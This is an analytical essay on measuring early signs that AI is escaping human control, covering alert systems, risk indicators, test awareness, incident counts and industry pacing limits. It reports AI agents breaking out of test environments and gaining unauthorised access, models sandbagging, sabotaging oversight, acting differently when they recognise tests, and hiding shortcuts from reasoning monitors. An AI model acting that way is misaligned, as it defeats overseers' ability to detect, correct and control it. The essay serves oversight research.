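In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the US government introduced a colour-coded terrorism alert with five levels, from green for low risk to red for severe. The national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour. Officials raised it to orange five times by the end of 2003, and after that they changed the alert only for particular targets, such as banks or public transport. They used red once, for flights from Britain in August 2006. From that month until the system ended in 2011, the national level stayed at yellow and the level for air travel at orange.

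Federal agencies had a list of precautions for each colour, but the public was mostly told to be vigilant. Officials often kept their reasons secret, so people could not judge whether a change was justified or later proved correct. An official who lowered the level would also take the blame if an attack followed. Security officials could protect themselves by leaving the level unchanged, like the aid officials who delayed funding for Somalia.

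A government task force reported in 2009 that the public lacked confidence in the system. The National Terrorism Advisory System replaced it in April 2011. It has two kinds of alert, "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for one that is also specific and about to happen. Each alert describes the threat as far as secrecy allows, explains what the government is doing and recommends precautions. It also has an end date, so it lapses unless officials extend it. But the conditions for an alert were so strict that the government had not issued one by December 2015, when it added a less urgent "bulletin" for general threats.

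### Levels, reasons and a public record

The bulletin supplied the kind of intermediate level that WHO's emergency committee had asked for in 2020. Graded levels let a maintainer give an early, uncertain warning without demanding an expensive response. For example, a breakout rate above two might commit a company to investigate and publish its findings, and a rate above three might commit it to disconnect its agents. Each level needs its own action. In a survey experiment with 2,006 Ukrainians, described in FREE Network's *Saving Lives During War* (2025), respondents rated evacuation messages as much more effective when they included a clear plan, while the style of persuasion made little difference. The experiment measured opinions of the messages and did not track whether people left.

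Stating a probability seems to help people tolerate false alarms. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports on research by LeClerc and Joslyn, who found that people were more likely to trust and follow warnings of snow and ice that included a probability. Someone who hears "30%" does not expect the event to happen every time. A maintainer of AI risk indicators could give only rough probabilities, because it would have few past incidents to calculate them from.

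Maintainers should also explain their errors. Trainor and colleagues note that the Weather Service has no procedure for telling the public that a tornado warning was false, or why. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that where false alarms are common, warnings become less effective over time at prompting early action. Explanations might limit that damage, since many of the people Trainor and colleagues surveyed distinguished between justified and unjustified false alarms. Publishing a full record of hits, misses and false alarms could reduce trust, since Lim and colleagues' respondents thought warnings were far more accurate than they were. But companies and insurers have the money and motive to keep their own count. They would probably discover a poor record anyway, and would then have reason to distrust the maintainer as well as the indicator.

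### Scoring a warning that prevented harm

A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster can look like a false alarm afterwards. Before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that stored years as two digits. Few serious failures followed, and many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. Critics pointed out that countries such as Italy had done much less and also had few failures. Defenders of the repairs replied that those countries depended less on computers and used software that others had already repaired.

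Weather services avoid part of this problem by scoring a warning on whether the danger occurred, regardless of whether it caused harm. A tornado warning counts as correct if a tornado touches down, even if everyone takes shelter and nobody is hurt. A maintainer could likewise count an AI warning as correct if investigators confirmed that an agent had been evading its controls, even if it did no damage.

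When people's response to a warning removes the danger, the absence of harm doesn't show that the warning was a false alarm. The indicator's maintainer should therefore publish two forecasts in advance, one for what will happen if people act and one for what will happen if they don't. Suppose the maintainer warns 100 companies that an agent has a 20% chance of causing a serious breach within a month unless they disconnect it. Sixty disconnect it and have no breach, while 8 of the other 40 have one. Counting every company without a breach as a false alarm would give 92 false alarms. But the forecast was accurate, since 8 is 20% of 40, and disconnection probably prevented about 12 breaches among the 60 companies that acted.

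That estimate assumes the two groups faced the same risk. Companies that kept the agent running may have been careless, or they may have had better safeguards, in which case the danger to the others was higher than 20%. If every company disconnects, no comparison group is left. Unlike forecasters, who cannot rerun a storm, developers could then run a saved copy of the agent in a sealed environment, without the correction, and see whether it misbehaves. However, an agent that recognises the test may behave well during it, so a clean result would not prove the alarm was false.

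## Measuring signs that AI is escaping control

Researchers have no past AI catastrophes to learn from, so they measure conditions and behaviour they expect to see before people lose control of AI. The indicators in use or under discussion fall into four types.

| Type | What it measures | Example | Timing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a model is able to do | Share of simulated cyberattacks it completes | Leads the danger, perhaps by years | A capable model may never misbehave |
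| Behaviour | What a model does when tested | How often it lies under pressure | Leads, if the test resembles real use | The model may recognise the test |
| Oversight | How much AI work people check and could stop | Share of agents' actions that someone reviews | Leads, because gaps open before accidents | The figures come from the company itself |
| Incident | What has already gone wrong | The breakout rate | Trails each failure, but may lead a larger one | It depends on detection and disclosure |

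Capability indicators give the earliest but least specific warning. A model must be able to copy itself to another server before it can do so without permission, but a model with that ability may never try. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers pretraining loss a good way to forecast a model's strength, but such general measures show even less about how a model will behave. Incident counts are the most concrete indicators, but a company could spend years in what Apollo Research calls a state of vulnerability without an incident.

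### Seven warning signs and a scale of levels

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, which Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) wrote for the American think tank, borrows a method from intelligence agencies. Analysts list in advance the signs they would expect before a serious threat, then look for evidence of each. The report lists seven signs:

- scheming, which means secretly pursuing unintended goals while appearing to comply
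- manipulation, such as exploiting vulnerable users or working with other AI systems to get around human control
- deception, which means systematically giving people false beliefs through lies or omissions
- self-preserving behaviour, meaning actions to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement
- unauthorised resource acquisition, such as gaining data, permissions or human help that nobody approved
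- goal misgeneralisation, when a model competently pursues a goal that worked in training but is wrong in a new situation
- model and behaviour drift, a gradual loss of alignment over repeated deployments, which could include a system changing its own design or training

Researchers have already seen each of these signs in experiments or products, so the levels depend on where and how often the signs appear.

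| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern across different settings |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
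| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, large-scale harm and few ways to contain it |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues intend the levels to help organisations choose proportionate safeguards and agree on how to respond before the danger becomes critical. They leave detailed measures to later publications. The levels are not binding, so each company or government would have to commit in advance to its own response to them.

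The definitions would also leave a maintainer with a lot of discretion. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. A maintainer could choose Level 1 because the company was testing the models at the time, Level 2 because the systems were real, or Level 4 if they regarded the break-ins as measurable harm. Two honest maintainers could therefore publish very different levels on the same day. The definitions also have no time limit, so old incidents could keep the level high indefinitely, as caution kept the American terrorism alert at yellow.

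### A score built from 29 tests

A numerical score leaves less room for such disputes. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, built one from an idea in criminology, that serious harm requires a motive, the ability to act on it and weak control. They divided these three factors into 13 aspects:

- misaligned motive: curiosity beyond the assigned task, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI, and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear)
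- harm-enabling capability: acting autonomously, carrying out cyberattacks, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- monitoring evasion: awareness of its situation, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), deception, persuasion, and sabotage of oversight

The researchers measured the aspects with 29 tasks, each scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more risk. They averaged the tasks within each aspect and the aspects within each factor. If *M*, *C* and *E* are the averages for motive, capability and evasion, the loss-of-control score is

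*M* × *C* × *E*.

The three factors are multiplied because all three are assumed to be necessary. A model with no harmful motive scores zero however capable it is, and halving any factor halves the score. The models tested scored between 0.06 and 0.17. A score of 0.17 does not mean a 17% chance of disaster, since a model would get that score by scoring about 0.55 on every factor. Huang and colleagues consider the current scores too low to indicate a substantial danger, but nobody knows what score would be high enough.

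Thirteen models were run through simulated situations in sealed environments to test whether the score predicts anything. The simulations covered four domains, each with five scenarios in 20 variations, for a total of 400 cases. In "autonomous misevolution", a model changes its own abilities in ways nobody authorised. In "malicious competition", it undermines other AI agents. In "covert scheming", it hides a second goal behind apparently obedient work. In "cooperative subversion", several AI systems work together to get around a restriction. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved the harmful goal and a monitoring model did not detect it.

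Models with higher scores failed more often. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84 (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none), so the score accounts for about 70% of the variation in failure rates between models. When the researchers compared individual scenarios as well as models, the correlation fell to 0.57, or about a third of the variation. By domain, it ranged from 0.51 to 0.64. The score is therefore better at ranking models than at predicting the circumstances in which one will fail.

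GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but GPT-5.2 failed less often because it was less inclined to evade monitoring, so capability alone did not explain the failure rates. The researchers also used the score to reduce failures. When they retrained one model on the motives where it had scored badly, its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%. It fell to 22% when they also told the monitor which forms of evasion to expect from that model.

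These results warrant caution. With 13 models, the plausible range for the main correlation is about 0.54 to 0.95 by a standard calculation, and five of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so they are not fully independent examples. The researchers built each scenario from the same aspects that make up the score, so the score probably matches the scenario results more closely than it would match accidents in real use. The monitor was GPT-4.1, an old model, and a better one would have caught more.

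Averaging can also hide a dangerous change. Suppose a model scores 0.4 for motive, 0.6 for capability and 0.4 for evasion, which multiply to a total of 0.096. If its sabotage score alone rose from 0.2 to 0.9, its evasion average would rise only to 0.54 and its total to 0.13. A maintainer should therefore publish the score for each aspect as well as the total.

Some of the tasks are also doubtful measures of danger. One test of curiosity counts how often a model asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous, which most users would want. A company could improve its score by training its model to guess instead.

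### Honesty as an early sign

Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in November 2025. The platform compares models from leading Chinese, American and European developers on cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It combines capability and safety tests, so if two models are equally powerful, the one with weaker safeguards receives a worse risk rating. Concordia AI treats honesty scores as an early sign of loss of control.

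The reasoning is plausible because people supervise AI agents partly by asking them what they have done, and false answers make every other problem harder to find. Honesty is also fairly easy to measure. MASK, a benchmark that Ren and colleagues published in 2025, uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes, then pressures it to state something else, which distinguishes lies from mistakes. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

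Outsiders can test whether a model lies under pressure without the developer's help, as long as they can use the model. But a model that lies under pressure may be obeying its operator. If it misleads a customer because the operator told it to, it is behaving badly but is still under the operator's control. Lies that a model tells its own operator, without instructions, would be a better sign of loss of control, but they are harder to provoke in a short test.

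### Measurements from inside a company

Outsiders cannot test how a company uses its own models. In September 2026, days after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of development, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which describes three measurements and includes figures from the company's own operations. Wheatley (2026) explains Anthropic's reasons for each measurement in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

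The first sign is the share of AI research led by AI. Anthropic is concerned that people may stop understanding how dangerous new models are if AI systems make the important research decisions. It estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Those figures rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If the models began applying the label "led" differently, the figure would change even if the work stayed the same, so people would need to check a sample of the ratings.

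The second is how well people oversee AI agents and can intervene in what they do. An agent may divide a job among dozens of others, which leaves the person who assigned the job several steps away from what those agents do. The third is how the company divides its computing power between kinds of work. Wheatley quotes Anthropic's view that computing power is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, which would make it useful in an agreement between companies that distrust one another.

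These measurements show how much damage misbehaviour could do and how likely someone is to notice it, but they don't detect misbehaviour itself. A rise from 1% to 26% in six months is an early warning because it happens whether or not a model ever acts against its instructions. It is also ambiguous, since a company may delegate more work because its models have become more reliable.

One company's figures do not allow comparison between companies. Anthropic described its methods so that others could use them, and it plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its own risk assessors.

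A first outside check followed in November. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI itself caused much of the acceleration (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Its estimate ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). A year's progress at the earlier speed would take about nine months at the low end of that range and four months at the high end.

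Readers can see METR's conclusion but cannot check most of the reasons for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Models of AI races show that this worry is legitimate, but the redactions mean that rivals who would have to slow down because of such a figure must take METR's word for it. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it needs the companies to give it access.

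### When a model recognises the test

A behaviour indicator is reliable only if a model acts in a test as it would elsewhere. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The best model did much better than chance, though not quite as well as people. The 13 models that Huang and colleagues studied scored an average of 0.71 for recognising monitoring and the stage of development, but only 0.18 for sandbagging and 0.21 for sabotage. This suggests that most models that notice oversight do not act against it, unless some behaved better because they recognised those tests too.

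A simple example shows how test awareness can distort an indicator. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks it believes are real and 1% of tasks it believes are tests. If it recognises 20% of tests, the measured rate is

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%.

If a later version recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate falls by two-thirds, to 2.8%, even though the model behaves the same in real use.

Models may already be doing better on safety tests partly because they recognise them. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained a model to avoid covert actions, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The training also made the model more likely to remark that it was probably being tested, and it behaved better when it did. The improvement was therefore probably only partly real, and the researchers could not fully separate the real part from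 the effect of recognising the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Maintainers can reduce the problem by making tests resemble ordinary work and by measuring behaviour in real use. They could also publish how often a model appeared to recognise each test. Readers could then put more trust in a falling rate of misbehaviour if recognition had not also risen.

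### The loss of visible reasoning

Researchers know about much of this test awareness only because many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Monitoring programs can scan that text for signs of bad intentions and flag them before any harmful action. The written reasoning is one of the few behaviour indicators that companies can collect continuously while models do real work.

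Models' visible reasoning is becoming less informative. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace monitoring this reasoning. An indicator that counts suspicious passages in models' reasoning could therefore fall while the danger rises.

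Training can spoil the signal more quickly. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the fall did not show that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

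Suppose a model takes 1,000 shortcuts before such a change and 1,000 after it. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning could find up to 888 of them before the change and only 636 after. The published figure would fall by 28% even though the model behaved the same way.

Google cited the episode to illustrate why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The penalty was accidental, so a promise not to train against the signal is not enough. If an indicator relied on models' reasoning, someone would need to check each company's training for this mistake. The indicator would also become less reliable if companies competed for good readings, because training a model to write more reassuring reasoning is much easier than changing how it behaves.

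### Counting incidents

Real-world incidents avoid some of these problems, because a break-in happened whatever the model believed about its situation. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of which occurred in May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Charting these cases by publication date would make the danger appear to rise into the autumn, while charting them by date of occurrence would make it appear to fall after June, perhaps only because nobody had yet found or published the later cases. A useful count needs both dates and a warning that the figures for recent months are incomplete.

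In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". During those three months, no Australian hospital or ministry could have restricted its own agents in response. By comparison, governments must report a dangerous outbreak to WHO within 24 hours of assessing it.

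A shorter reporting deadline helps only after a company has found the incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that reporting duties, including those in the EU's AI Act, begin when a company knows about an incident. Anthropic had to search 481 million transcripts to find four models that had reached the open internet. A company that never searches avoids that expense and has no findings to report.

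On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. That disclosure prompted Anthropic, a rival, to review its own records, and Anthropic published its three incidents nine days later. The count of known incidents rose because people had looked for break-ins that had already happened, so an investor who treated the new total as a sign of growing danger would have been wrong.

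Maintainers could counter this by publishing how much each company searched, since three incidents found in a full review are not comparable to three found in a small sample. Outsiders can also supply reports that do not depend on the developer. In November 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published an account, listed in its *Our latest work*, of AI agents that had attempted exploits on its website the previous month during another organisation's tests. Victims will miss intrusions that do no visible damage, but they have less reason than developers to keep quiet about the ones they notice.

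People must also agree on what to count. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says its three incidents began with a setup mistake in an outside company's test environment, which gave the models internet access. Anthropic had removed some of the models' safeguards for the test. It attributes what followed partly to poor security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. All three incidents would count as unauthorised access, but perhaps none would count as a deliberate escape.

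*Documented AI Agent Incidents* grades cases by how much oversight someone would have needed to catch or stop the agent. Its four tiers run from staying within the limits of a task to resisting an active investigation or shutdown. This measure is more relevant to loss of control than financial damage is, because an agent that resists shutdown and breaks nothing may be a worse sign than one that accidentally deletes a valuable file. Another AI model places each incident within its tier, so humans again need to check the results. The list relies mostly on public reports, and its compilers say they cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept private.

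A count of zero may only mean that a detector was off. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's program for detecting conversations about biological weapons did not run on one of its systems for collecting feedback from contractors. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had 133 million conversations on that system. The setting that disabled blocking also disabled the record of what should have been blocked, so nothing looked wrong. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations, examined 62 flagged ones by hand and found no misuse that had given real help to an attacker. Regular test alarms would have revealed the fault much sooner, and a maintainer could require companies to publish the results of such tests.

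Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of the incidents that nobody found. If one search finds *a* incidents, another finds *b*, and *c* appear in both, the estimated total is

*ab* / *c*.

Biologists estimate the size of animal populations by comparing two searches, and the same method can estimate how many AI breakouts have been missed. For example, a company's monitor finds 20 breakouts, an outside auditor finds 15 in the same logs, and 10 are on both lists. The auditor found half of the monitor's 20, which suggests that its 15 are about half of the total, or 30. The two searches found 25 different breakouts between them, so about five remain undiscovered. The method assumes that the searches are independent, but an incident that is hard for one to find is likely to be hard for the other. The true total is therefore probably higher than the estimate, though even a low estimate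 is better than assuming that none were missed.

### Checking an indicator without a catastrophe

The Basel Committee tested its credit measure against past crises, but no one can test an AI indicator this way because there have been no AI catastrophes. If a permanent loss of control provided the first test, nobody would be left to use the result. The Institute for Security and Technology has seen all seven of its warning signs, but acknowledges that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist.

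The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety. Even if the chance of one were 45% a year, five years would pass without one about 5% of the time. Five years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only very high annual risk, and even that conclusion assumes the risk stayed constant while the models changed.

Researchers can partly test an indicator or an auditor by building a fault into a model and seeing whether it is detected. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover what it was. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could only question the model as a customer would, failed. This is direct evidence about missed alarms, and it suggests that a maintainer without access to a model's internals or training data would miss more. But people designed the hidden objective, and one that emerged by accident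 might look different.

The simulations by Huang and colleagues are another partial check. A stronger check would compare scores with events in real use. Before each release, a maintainer would publish the model's score and a forecast of its breakout rate over the next six months, then compare the forecast with the actual rate. The company could not adjust the forecast afterwards, and the outcome would not come from the people who designed the score. Breakouts are frequent enough for this comparison to be possible, provided companies search for them equally hard.

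A successful comparison would show that the indicator predicts ordinary incidents, but it would be evidence about catastrophes only to the extent that both have the same causes. Anthropic warns in its *Risk Report* that models' capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow, so an indicator that worked for one generation may fail for the next. Maintainers would have to repeat the comparison for each generation, and in the first months after a release they would be relying on a relationship checked only on older models.

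## AI companies' thresholds and the proposed common limit

Some AI companies already publish thresholds and pre-agreed responses in frontier safety frameworks, policies that set out which abilities would make a model too dangerous to train or release without better protection. Each company chooses its own thresholds, runs its own tests and can rewrite its policy. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a common limit that all the companies would measure in a similar way and promise not to pass until people could monitor AI better.

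### From a test result to a safeguard

A framework starts from a specific danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test for this ability, a company might ask novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without. Suppose 35% of those with the model succeed, compared with 10% of those without it. If the company has set its threshold at a gain of 20 percentage points, the model has crossed it and the company must add safeguards. These usually include filters that block dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model.

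Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, calls such promises if-then commitments. People who disagree about how fast AI is advancing can still agree on them, because nobody has to do anything until a model crosses the threshold. Sixteen companies signed similar commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The approach depends on accurate tests, which are harder to obtain now that models often detect when someone is testing them.

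In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without being sure that the model had reached one of the company's thresholds. It could not rule out that the model would give serious help to someone trying to make a weapon of mass destruction. OpenAI did much the same two months later, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology. Both companies acted on uncertain signs, as a good early warning system requires. But they could still sell their products with the safeguards in place, so these cases are weak evidence about what a company would do if its policy required it to stop.

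The first case also shows that a company can ease its own requirements without needing outside approval. About a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model had to meet, so that the standard no longer required protection against some sophisticated insiders. The change may have been sensible, since few companies can stop a determined employee who works with the model every day.

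### Promises that depend on rivals

In its first framework, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In October 2024, it added a clause, which it kept in its 2025 revisions, saying it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

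OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025, which lets it adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promises to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

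Anthropic went further in February 2026 with a new framework that separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The framework drops the general promise to stop training when safeguards are inadequate, though Anthropic would still consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Reviewers who later graded Anthropic for the Future of Life Institute complained that this retreat had weakened safety frameworks elsewhere.

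The argument for these clauses is reasonable. If a rival has already released a dangerous model, a second one adds less risk than the first did, and a company that stops alone loses its customers and its influence over what happens next. But if every promise includes such a clause, one careless release can weaken them all. For example, if four companies promise to keep strict safeguards unless a competitor passes the threshold without them, a fifth company that promised nothing can free the other four from their commitments.

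A shared indicator could help or hurt here. As long as it showed every company below the threshold, no company could use a rumour about a rival as an excuse to invoke its escape clause. But if it showed one company above the threshold, all the others would learn at the same time that their escape clauses applied.

### Two pauses and the calls to slow down together

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in August and September 2026. On 18 August, it announced a two-week halt to part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that the company did so after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access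 to the internet. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

Both of OpenAI's pauses followed an incident inside the company. No public indicator had crossed a threshold, and no rival had agreed to stop at the same time. Anthropic evidently did not halt development in response, since it released new models in August and September and its charts show more powerful internal models from the same months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between its two pauses.

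In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and that competition prevented any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, Kaplan, and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki.

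The signatories did not promise to slow down themselves. But John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. In the two-company game, slowing down is worthwhile only if each side thinks the other is likely to slow down too. A public list of the rival's senior scientists who signed is some evidence that it would, although scientists do not always decide what their companies do.

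Amodei called for a slowdown in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that safety measures needed time to catch up. The same month, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the opposite view, saying that the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios.

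Anthropic then slowed down on its own, despite its earlier doubts about acting alone. On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay and announced that the company had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he denied any specific incident had prompted the delay and still considered a full stop infeasible and undesirable. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it also reassigned more than 100 technical employees to work such as alignment.

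*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, the delay would halve its lead. Anthropic paused without waiting for a common threshold, so the delay is evidence that a company will sometimes slow down alone, but it is little evidence of whether a shared indicator can make several do so.

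### Pachocki's common limit

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed pretraining loss as a measure that companies could use to set such a threshold. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model then predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI calls this measure log-perplexity.

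Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. A program called a tokeniser splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Someone looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. If the probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

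For example, if a model assigned probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80% to three correct tokens, its losses would be 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, an average of 0.77. A model that assigned 100% to every correct token would have an average loss of zero.

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures for the first time. The company measures them on its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. The last column below converts each loss into the average (geometric mean) probability a model gave to the correct token.

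| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.76 | 47% |
| Unreleased OpenAI model, November 2026 | 0.73 | 48% |
| Where Pachocki expects the next major abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

Small changes in loss have accompanied large changes in ability. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) notes that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki does not know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks companies may not be testing for them yet. He expects the usual methods of checking a model's behaviour to work less well in that range, because models will recognise tests more often.

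Pachocki therefore wants companies to agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would promise not to cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Companies would also agree on how to evaluate such models and how to challenge one another's safety arguments. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be or when it should start. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast, not a limit he proposed.

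Companies may have little time to choose a limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the faster rate continues, OpenAI's loss will fall from 0.732, the value for its November model, to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four. At the older rate, reaching 0.70 would have taken almost a year and a half. This projection is rough, partly because METR left the unreleased model out of its fit.

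The acceleration is also uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape comes from how it was measured. OpenAI admits that its test text is small. It also changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected the figures for this. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve.

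Anthropic's loss, measured on different test text from OpenAI's, also fell faster in 2026, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's speed-up is purely a measurement error. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, lists Anthropic's loss as 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. Loss therefore fell by about 0.020 a year in the first period and 0.043 a year in the second. Because Anthropic's rate of improvement only about doubled, basing a limit on OpenAI's recent trend could lead to badly wrong estimates of when other companies would reach it.

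### Comparing two companies' models

The companies use different test texts and different tokenisers, so these figures don't show that Anthropic's models predict text three times as well as OpenAI's. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's tokeniser produces many more tokens per word, which lowers the average loss per token.

An invented case shows how large this effect can be. Two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of text equally well, and each has a total loss of 200. The first company's tokeniser splits the text into 250 tokens and the second company's into 330. Their losses per token are

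200 / 250 = 0.80 and 200 / 330 = 0.61.

If the common limit were 0.70 per token, the second company would have to stop and the first could continue, although their models are equally good. Dividing by bytes instead gives both models a loss of 0.20 per byte, because the number of bytes does not depend on the tokeniser. Several OpenAI employees responded to the criticism by saying that such an adjustment would be easy and that Pachocki had not made a detailed proposal.

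Per-byte scoring works only if both companies use the same text, and the choice of text can change which one ranks higher. A company that trained heavily on code would appear more advanced on a test made of code than on one made of medical articles. A broad mixture would be fairer, but someone would still have to decide how much of each kind of text to include.

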